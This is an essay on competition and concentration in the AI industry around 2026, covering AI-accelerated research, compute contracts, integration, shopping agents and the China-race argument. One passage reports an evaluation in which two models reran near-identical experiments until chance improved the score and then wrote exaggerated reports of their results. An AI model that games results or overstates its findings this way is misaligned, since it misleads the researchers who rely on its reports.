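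The new revenue has also gone to a few companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3 to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x. Todd notes that revenue pays for more compute, which helps a developer build its next model and earn more. A developer could use this cycle to pull ahead of its rivals even if AI contributed nothing to research.

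### Can one developer pull away?

If AI does contribute to research, a lead could grow much faster. In Korinek and Vipra's account, the laboratory with the best internal model writes code and tests ideas faster than its rivals, so it finishes the next model sooner. That model speeds up its research again, and the gap keeps widening as long as new improvements don't become too hard to find. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and the laboratory that owns it ends up with a monopoly.

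The best evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to measure models' overall ability. METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

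*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and the estimate falls to 1.4x when models from other laboratories are included. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

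Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. If that is correct, Anthropic knows things about building models that would help its competitors, and a leader would need this kind of secret to stay ahead.

But a company that speeds up pulls away only if it is moving faster than its rivals. Suppose a leader works at twice the old pace and a follower at one and a half times. In a year, the leader makes what used to be 24 months of progress and the follower makes 18, so the gap widens by six months of progress at the old pace. If both work at twice the old pace, the gap in ability stays the same, but the follower reaches the leader's current level in half the time.

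Anthropic's rivals seem to be speeding up as well. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the top two models on Epoch AI's index in November 2026 were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A company's lead might not show up in public rankings, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are counted.

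In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms alone account for the faster pace, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, doubling the pace therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

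Cotra raises this estimate to about 10x because the easiest ideas get used up sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12x. By Cotra's reasoning, AI assistance has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, which makes a runaway lead harder to achieve. But the same formula favours companies with a lot of compute. If two laboratories have equally good AI assistants and equally skilled staff, the one with four times the compute for experiments improves its algorithms twice as fast.

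A test by Epoch AI shows how far AI is from doing this research alone. Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new training method, and judged them against one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results.

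Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for how slowly the model's method trained. It apparently did this by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that exaggerated their findings. The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but they still couldn't match its results. The test covered one task based on one invention, so other kinds of research might give different results.

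The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because METR measured how much faster people work with AI, while Epoch AI measured what AI can do without people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon. As long as the loop depends on skilled people, a rival can hire some of them and learn part of what the leader knows. Full automation would remove that way of catching up.

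### How followers catch up

xAI shows that a newcomer can reach the frontier quickly. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and seventeen months later its Grok-2 model was among the top three. Korinek and Vipra treat this as evidence that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. But few people can spend that much, and xAI also got training data from Musk's social network X. At the end of 2025, the company, now SpaceXAI, still had the least compute of the five main developers.

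A follower can also copy a stronger model through distillation. It sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. At OpenAI's 2024 price of $1 for 100,000 tokens, a follower could have bought 100 billion tokens of answers for $1 million, less than 1 percent of the compute bill for Gemini Ultra. It would still have needed a capable model to train, but it could have avoided many of the failed experiments behind the stronger one.

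Distillation works best for catching up, because a model trained on another model's answers rarely learns to do what that model cannot. It also requires access to the stronger model, so a leader can prevent it by keeping its best model for its own researchers, but it then forgoes the revenue from selling access. A developer that needs that revenue to pay for its next data centre may not be able to withhold the model for long. But if the model sped up the developer's own research enough, using it internally could be worth more than selling access.

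Open-weight models make catching up easier still, because a newcomer can download one and improve it without paying for pre-training. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on its index since January, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The gap in ability had grown from about 7 points to 8, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

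More recent estimates cover particular skills, and most of them show a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. The UK's AI Security Institute put the delay in cybersecurity at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These figures don't replace the four-month estimate, because a model can be further behind in one skill than it is overall.

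How far followers lag also depends on whether one measures the lag in time or in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time scored 60 points on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2. A follower can therefore have a short delay but a sizeable gap in ability if the best models have just improved. And if the best models are improving twice as fast as they used to, a follower that stays four months behind is further behind in ability than before.

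Even so, open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. Customers whose tasks need only the abilities of an earlier leading model can choose among many suppliers. In July 2026, Tunguz (2026) found that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and that DeepSeek's V4 Flash was roughly 90 percent cheaper. DeepSeek competes at these prices even though US export controls limit its access to chips.

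Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide real competition only as long as a few companies keep paying to train and release them. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it made its money from advertising, and doing so helped it compete as a latecomer. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also release their models, but they earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. If training costs keep rising, developers of open-weight models may stop releasing their best ones or fall further behind.

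Cheaper training helps companies that follow the leaders more than it helps those trying to join them. When an algorithm halves the compute needed for a given ability, a follower can reach last year's standard for half the price. A leader is more likely to spend the same amount on a better model. In Sutton's terms, developers choose their fixed costs to keep up with each other, so greater efficiency improves the best models without making it cheaper to join the leaders.

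### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts these possibilities into four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital a developer needs to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most, besides suppliers of chips and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers and distributors of applications |
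| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application makers |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Companies with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | A few frontier developers |

In the Generic AI scenario, models resemble medicines whose patents have expired. Training becomes cheap, many companies catch up, and no developer can charge much more than its costs. In Brent Crude AI, named after a standard grade of oil, customers don't care whose model they use, but only very large companies can afford to produce one. In Specialized Frontiers, general-purpose models are also largely interchangeable, but a company can gain a lasting lead in a field where it has data that others lack. In Big AI, each new generation of models needs more compute, data and money than the last and still brings a clear advantage. Gahntz argues that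 only this last scenario would justify what investors now pay for shares in the frontier developers.

At the end of 2026, developers clearly need a lot of capital, so the market is closer to Brent Crude AI or Big AI than to the other two. It is harder to tell how interchangeable the models are. Prices are low, open-weight models are a few months behind, and two developers share the top of Epoch AI's index, which all point towards Brent Crude AI. The research loop points towards Big AI, especially if the best models stay inside the companies that build them. Either market could have few developers. In Brent Crude AI, price competition would leave them with thin profits and drive out the weaker ones, while in Big AI the survivors could raise their prices.

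A large and lasting fall in training costs could still lead to Generic AI, but only if customers stopped paying extra for the newest model, because otherwise developers would spend their savings on building a better one. Even under Generic AI, according to Gahntz, the suppliers of chips and compute would do well, because every developer would still need hardware to run its models.

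## What control of chips, clouds and assistants does to markets

A developer can lead the market for AI models and still depend on a competitor for the compute that runs them. Competition authorities call a company dominant when it can set prices and terms without much regard for rivals or customers. Dependence is a relationship between two particular companies in which one could not quickly find a substitute for the other.

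Anthropic, a market leader, had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). But it depends heavily on compute rented from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which have AI models of their own.

### From investor to cloud to chip

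OpenAI and Anthropic have signed most of the publicly known compute contracts, measured by value. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a small tracking service, counts $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. These are face values, and some contracts state only an upper limit, so the two developers may spend less.

Some of OpenAI's suppliers are also its investors. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese company SoftBank. It also announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia compute for running models.

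Most of what OpenAI has promised to spend goes to cloud companies, including about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. AIStockWire lists another $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together. Anthropic's share is at least $110 billion, so OpenAI's is probably about $138 billion. The cloud companies then have to buy chips. Oracle raised $20 billion in November and said its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle has bought many Nvidia chips for OpenAI, so some of Nvidia's investment can return to Nvidia as sales.

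Critics call this circular spending, but Amazon's $50 billion covers only a little over a third of what OpenAI seems to have promised Amazon. OpenAI must find the rest elsewhere, and its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank HSBC that OpenAI's plans cost about $207 billion more than it has secured.

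Anthropic's contracts are better known because the company had to describe them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The table combines the terms in Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) with the higher Google minimum that Rijo reports.

| Supplier | Financing agreed in 2026 | Anthropic's commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10 billion of shares, up to $20 billion more | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
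| Amazon | About $5 billion of shares, up to $15 billion more | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Owns shares, terms not given | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or in part if capacity never arrives |
| SpaceXAI | – | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | From early 2027, on 90 days' notice |

Even if Anthropic drew all the new financing, the money would cover about a quarter of the Google minimum and less than a fifth of the Amazon minimum.

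Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is its most flexible and its riskiest, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. No other supplier could easily replace that much compute in three months, and SpaceXAI might want it back for its own models.

The chips an AI company uses may belong to a separate company that exists only to own them. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors describes one such company, which bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google produce the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, much of the loss could fall on Broadcom.

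Anthropic has purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion that run until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Its customers have made no comparable commitments, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these obligations would reduce its margins if demand slowed.

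The suppliers' shares give them little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The suppliers' influence comes from their contracts. Amazon, for instance, provides its extra financing in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity under their agreements.

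### How suppliers can use their position

A supplier forecloses a competitor when it withholds something the competitor needs, or offers it only on worse terms. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, whose programming tool competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf lost an important supplier but stayed in business, because it could still use other developers' models and get some access to Claude through third parties. A commentary from the American research institute Brookings argues that new companies cannot compete properly when their supplier is also a rival that can "pull the plug at will".

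Exclusivity means that one company agrees to deal only with another in some part of its business. Microsoft was at first OpenAI's only cloud supplier. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, reported in 2025 that OpenAI could use other clouds, but that businesses could connect their software to OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI has become much freer to choose its suppliers, as its contracts with Oracle and Amazon show.

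Self-preferencing occurs when a company favours its own product on a service that its competitors also rely on. Google has built Gemini into its search engine, where it reaches millions of people. Rival developers cannot put their assistants there. This exclusion matters more because an American court ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search.

Lock-in makes it expensive to leave a supplier even when a better one appears. If Anthropic moved $12 billion of its promised Google spending to a cheaper cloud, it would still owe Google the shortfall, so it could pay for the same computing twice. Technical lock-in can add to the cost, because engineers who have tuned a model for one kind of chip must redo some of that work for another.

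### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the country's two main competition authorities, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They had studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents the commission had ordered the companies to provide.

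The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue, along with varying rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The cloud companies also gained rights to some of the developers' technology and saw confidential technical and business information. The developers received discounted compute but had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud.

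The staff had three concerns about competition. Other companies might find it harder to get compute and skilled engineers, developers might find it harder to switch cloud providers, and the cloud providers might learn things about AI development that their competitors could not. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending commitments have since grown so much that the contracts in the study now look small. Exclusivity has weakened, as both companies have signed with several clouds. AI Now describes a shift from exclusivity to mutual dependence. A developer is safer with four suppliers than with one, but if all four contracts require it to pay for unused compute, a fifth supplier will struggle to win its business.

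### Hiring a company without buying it

A large company can also get most of what it wants from a start-up without a merger. It hires the founders and the best researchers, then pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The start-up uses the fee to pay its investors and continues with its remaining staff. Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in 2024 worked this way.

These deals can avoid a merger review. American law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets in advance so that the authorities can object. Hiring people does not count as buying assets, and a licence usually does not either if the seller can still license the same technology to others. These deals also barely change the usual measures of concentration, because a young start-up has almost no market share.

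Windsurf made one of these deals a month after it lost access to Claude. Its planned sale to OpenAI fell through, and Google hired its chief executive and several researchers. Google also paid a reported $2.4 billion, mainly for a licence. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company within days.

A competition authority can still examine such a deal if the law lets it consider more than its legal form. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been only a weak competitor.

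Most of these deals probably make little difference to competition individually. They may also encourage founders and investors to start companies, since a large company might pay for them later, and rules against the deals could stop engineers from changing jobs. The harm to competition comes from many deals together, because some of the start-ups might have become serious competitors.

### When an assistant does the shopping

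Many people now use assistants that act for them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents since the middle of 2026 (Colville, 2026, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*). Such an agent can compare running shoes, pick a pair and place the order. Unlike a search engine, which shows its user a page of shops, an agent may choose one shop without showing any of the others.

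If customers shop only through one AI agent, its owner could gain power over sellers. Suppose a shop makes a $20 profit on a pair of shoes, and the agent's owner demands a $15 commission. If the customer would otherwise buy from the shop's own website, the shop should refuse. But if the customer buys only through the agent, refusing loses the shop the whole $20, while paying leaves it with $5. The shop is better off paying any commission below $20 than losing the sale, so it can end up giving the agent's owner almost all its profit.

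Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. It can occur even when several companies offer agents, because each controls access to its own users. Competition for those users may keep agents cheap or free, but it does not protect the shops, which have to deal with every popular agent.

The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, warns about dominant AI agents in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026). Colville, summarising the report, expects that a company with a dominant agent could charge excessive commissions, favour sellers who pay for placement, and use personal data to set a different price for each customer. He argues that companies such as Google and Microsoft have a head start because they can connect their agents to products people already use, and he lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft.

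These are predictions about a market that is only months old, and Colville accepts that the risks are lower if users can easily change agents. There is some evidence that they can. *Get An Agent Who Works For You* (Battelle, 2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, was the most downloaded app soon after its launch. Anthropic's rapid growth also shows that customers will spend heavily on a product that was not the early leader.

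But people who download a new agent may still be using their old one. Muse also came from a company that already had billions of users, so its success doesn't show that a start-up could do the same. In 2024, OpenAI kept a large lead in users even after many laboratories had matched its older models.

People may also find it harder to leave an agent than a chatbot. A chatbot user can easily ask a competitor the same question. But an agent may have stored its user's shoe size, payment details and past complaints, and may have access to their email and calendar. A new agent would have to acquire all of this. Nobody yet knows how many people will switch after using an agent for a year or two. Colville's prediction is less likely to come true if users can take their records with them.

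Sellers can also resist by blocking AI agents. *Why AI Agents Will Live or Die on Permission* (Webster, 2026) argues that the agents that last will be those that businesses invite in. A large retailer can block an agent and expect many customers to come to its website anyway, but a small shop that blocks one may lose the sale.

Agents might also weaken the companies that control online shopping today. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, says that AI applications may change how online markets connect buyers and sellers, though established companies still have important advantages. An agent that searched every shop could reduce a seller's dependence on Amazon or on Google's advertisements, but the seller would gain little if it then depended on Google's agent. The effect on users depends on whom the agent serves, and the Open Markets Institute's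 *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that users should at least know when their agent is acting for a company.

### Prices, margins and newcomers

So far, the clearest effect of concentration is on developers' margins. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. Growth has greatly improved its margin since then, but these costs still took 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

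Anthropic ran short of compute in the third quarter and used $5.0 billion of it under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, although $2.0 billion of the costs came from a programme that matches donations. Anthropic seems to have paid more for compute instead of turning customers away. If compute stays scarce, developers may have to pass more of its cost on to customers.

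Model prices have mostly fallen, but this does not show that every stage of the market is competitive. Developers may be selling cheaply while cloud companies and chip designers make large profits. Agents could similarly hide costs from customers, because a shop that pays commission on sales made through agents may raise its prices for everyone, including customers who never use one.

Long-term contracts make compute harder for newcomers to find. A cloud company that has promised most of its new capacity to OpenAI or Anthropic has less to offer anyone else. It may also prefer a famous tenant because lenders will finance the building more readily. Newcomers are further disadvantaged if they have to buy at the short-term price.

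Big developers can also help new suppliers enter the market. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts of capacity from TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). Few smaller customers could have placed an order that large. Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Both moves should reduce dependence on Nvidia or the largest clouds.

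Businesses that build products on a model can often switch to another, but their supplier may copy a successful product or, as happened to Windsurf, restrict their access. A careful business will keep a second model ready, which costs money but makes its main supplier's threats less serious.

### What integration saves

A company that owns several stages of production can sometimes charge less than separate companies would. When a cloud company and a developer both have market power, each adds its own markup and customers pay both, which economists call double marginalisation.

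Suppose a developer can sell 100 − P units of an AI service at a price of P dollars, and the compute for each unit costs the cloud company $20. If the cloud company charges the developer w dollars per unit, the developer's best price is halfway between w and 100:

P = (100 + w)/2

It then sells (100 − w)/2 units. The cloud company earns (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is highest when w is $60. A single company that owned both stages would ignore w and choose the price P that maximised (P − 20)(100 − P).

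| | Two companies | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Price that customers pay | $80 | $60 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 |
| Total profit | $1,200 | $1,600 |

With a single owner, customers pay a quarter less and total profit rises by a third. These gains are a reason to integrate, but a contract can sometimes produce them without a merger. If the developer agrees to pay a fixed sum for 40 units, using one more of them costs it nothing extra, so it will lower its price to $60 to sell them all, as the single company would. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon may have a similar effect.

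Integration also makes coordination easier. Google can design its chips and models together and plan data centres around both. This is harder for separate companies, because a cloud company that builds a site for one developer could be left without a tenant, and a developer that relies on one site could later face higher rent. Long contracts reduce both risks. They also seem to save money, since Anthropic's costs are lower under them.

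Some authors go further and defend large companies as such. Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, rejects the idea that a few dominant firms will stifle innovation. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2026) argues that the hope of monopoly profits can encourage companies to innovate, so action against AI companies could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. The heavy spending and rapid progress of recent years partly support this view. But that spending came from companies that feared losing to each other, and they would have less to fear if some of them merged.

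The savings have to be weighed against the risk of foreclosure. A cloud company with no model of its own wants every developer as a customer. Once it owns a developer, it may earn more by giving that developer the best chips and making rival developers wait. Prices could fall at first, then rise after the rivals had left the market.

### If the boom ends

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railways could make the AI industry more concentrated, as dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

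American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. The worst peaked in the early 1870s, when companies were spending $400 million a year on construction, nearly 5 percent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Many had borrowed heavily and failed when the money ran out. The tracks were still useful, so stronger companies and bankers took over the bankrupt lines and combined them into larger systems.

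AI companies are also borrowing heavily. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest more than $740 billion in 2026, between 2 and 3 percent of American GDP. Global Rift reports that these four and Oracle have borrowed $326 billion this year, three times as much as in all of last year. In the third quarter, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in.

Even so, the largest companies could probably survive a crash. Global Rift cites estimates from the investment firm PIMCO that the five largest cloud companies will invest about $690 billion in 2026, or 94 percent of the cash their businesses generate. That implies they will generate about $730 billion. If they halved their investment, they would have nearly $390 billion a year left to repay debt or buy other companies. Some of their cash comes from AI developers and would disappear in a crash, but most comes from advertising,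 software and retail.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no such businesses to fall back on. The $81.3 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares in November would cover little more than a year of its commitments if it had no revenue. If its sales stopped growing, its largest suppliers would also be among its largest creditors. Google and Amazon have agreed to limit their holdings in Anthropic to 14.99 and 12 percent respectively, but each can waive its own limit. The founders' votes would still protect Anthropic from an unwanted takeover, but would count for much less in a bankruptcy, where creditors come before shareholders.

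The comparison with railways has limits. Tracks last for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so the buyer of a bankrupt AI company would get fewer lasting assets. A railway could also be the only practical route between two towns, whereas a failed AI developer's customers could switch to another model if enough developers remained. And until recently, the big technology companies paid for most of the AI boom from their profits, while the railways raised their money in other ways.

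A crash could help newcomers, because indebted cloud companies might have to rent out or sell their chips cheaply. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, adds that open-weight models could remain useful to everyone after a bust. But it argues that the benefits would probably not spread as widely as after earlier booms, because the same few companies own so much of the infrastructure. They could leave their chips idle or use them for their own products instead of selling them to a competitor.

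Much would depend on how regulators treated the sales. American merger guidelines allow a company to buy a failing competitor if the competitor cannot recover and has no other reasonable buyer. Global Rift expects the industry's debts and compute contracts to come due together in 2027 and 2028. If several developers failed at once, only the richest companies could afford to bid, so the FTC might have to approve mergers it would have blocked a year earlier.

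## National rivalry as an argument for favouring large firms

Regulators who try to restrain a large American technology company often hear that China would benefit. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. AI developers now use the same argument to support a longer list of requests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's proposals for the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan. OpenAI cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright rules.

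The full argument has three premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will be more secure than its rivals, perhaps decisively so.
2. American leadership depends on the largest American AI companies.
3. Restraining those companies would cost the country its lead.

If all three are true, a government that wants security should support its largest AI companies and avoid restraining them. Economists call companies that a state favours in this way national champions.

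### Does the leader win?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the most far-reaching version of the first premise, which it calls the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, once AI does most AI research itself, even a small lead keeps growing. The leading country then uses its better AI to develop weapons, such as swarms of drones, missile defences that could stop a nuclear attack, or cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from striking back. With these it could shut down every other country's AI programme, by threat or by force.

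Any of these steps could fail. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to steal whatever gives the leader its advantage. The doctrine also depends on the leading country being able to control an AI far more capable than its own experts.

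*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a lead is unlikely to last long enough to matter. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model was 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and only 1.7 percent ahead in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China at the time. Users' votes don't always reflect differences that appear only in difficult work, and these figures are now old. But in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which come from China, were only about four months behind the best closed models.

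A lead of four months would decide little unless AI had begun to do AI research on its own. It could still be useful in a war, because a model months ahead might find weaknesses in an enemy's computers first. This gives security agencies a reason to want good models, as they want good aircraft, but it doesn't mean that one country will win a permanent advantage.

### What China is competing for

China is a serious competitor. According to Segal, it had 15 percent of the total performance of the world's large AI computing clusters in May 2025, second to the United States with about 75 percent, and it trains nearly half of the world's leading AI researchers. DeepSeek charges less than American developers. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion,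 companies' advances can also become military advances, even if the military did not request them.

Critics accept most of this but deny that China is in the race that American companies describe. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke write that China's leaders have not made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a national goal, and that most influential policy advisers there doubt it is close. AGI means AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. The Chinese government mainly wants businesses to use AI, so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

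Chinese policy in 2026 mostly suggests that the country is not racing to build AGI. Its five-year plan, published in March, says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI at all. According to Transformer, Beijing has also made no concerted attempt to gather the country's compute in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues also found that China did not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence.

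This evidence has limits. Chinese officials debate policy in private, so outsiders have to infer their aims from published plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they invest far less in it than American companies do. Beijing could also change its mind if American talk of a race convinced it that it had to join one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument is therefore strong against the dominance doctrine, which depends on a rival pursuing the same goal. It is weaker against appeals to ordinary rivalry, because countries also compete by spreading AI through factories and armed forces.

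American officials also disagree about what winning the AI race means. Several of President Biden's advisers feared that China would reach AGI first, which was a reason to deny it chips. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, Nvidia helps America win when it sells chips in China. The wish to beat China can therefore justify opposite policies, which benefit different companies.

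### Are the largest companies the source of the lead?

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the main security argument against national champions. Corrigan accepts part of the case for them. Large companies control most of the data, compute and money that modern AI needs, and they compete with Chinese companies that have close state support. If these large companies declined, American leadership in AI would almost certainly decline too.

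Corrigan argues that protecting large firms from competition would make them worse at innovating. His main example is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Bell Labs invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but AT&T kept them off the market because it feared for its existing business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Follow-on innovation in fields outside telecommunications rose by 15 percent, and former Bell Labs employees helped build the American semiconductor industry.

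Concentration can also harm security directly. The Pentagon has found that it gets worse terms when few defence contractors remain. A country that relies on one supplier can lose many services at once. In July 2024, for example, a fault at the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in airports, hospitals and government agencies. If every American developer builds models in the same way, a foreign company with a different method can surprise them all. Corrigan thinks DeepSeek did this when American export controls forced it to train models more efficiently.

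Bell Labs is an awkward example because AT&T's monopoly profits paid for its research. Corrigan also cites a study that found that innovation rises with competition up to a point, then falls as profits become too thin to pay for research. AI developers could in principle be past that point, but so far competition has made them spend more on research and compute, and investors have been willing to fund it.

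The industry's recent history also supports Corrigan's view. OpenAI was a fairly small company when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, now has one of the two best models. If a government had protected the largest AI companies of 2021, it would have shielded Google from both of them. The United States needs companies that can pay to develop frontier models, but it has had little reason to choose which ones.

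### What does restraint cost?

The third premise, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the "low drag" assumption, is that rules slow developers down enough to affect the race. The paper disputes this by citing cases in which regulation helped companies. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut by 58 percent the time it needed to clear outside data for use. In Britain, financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision later received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

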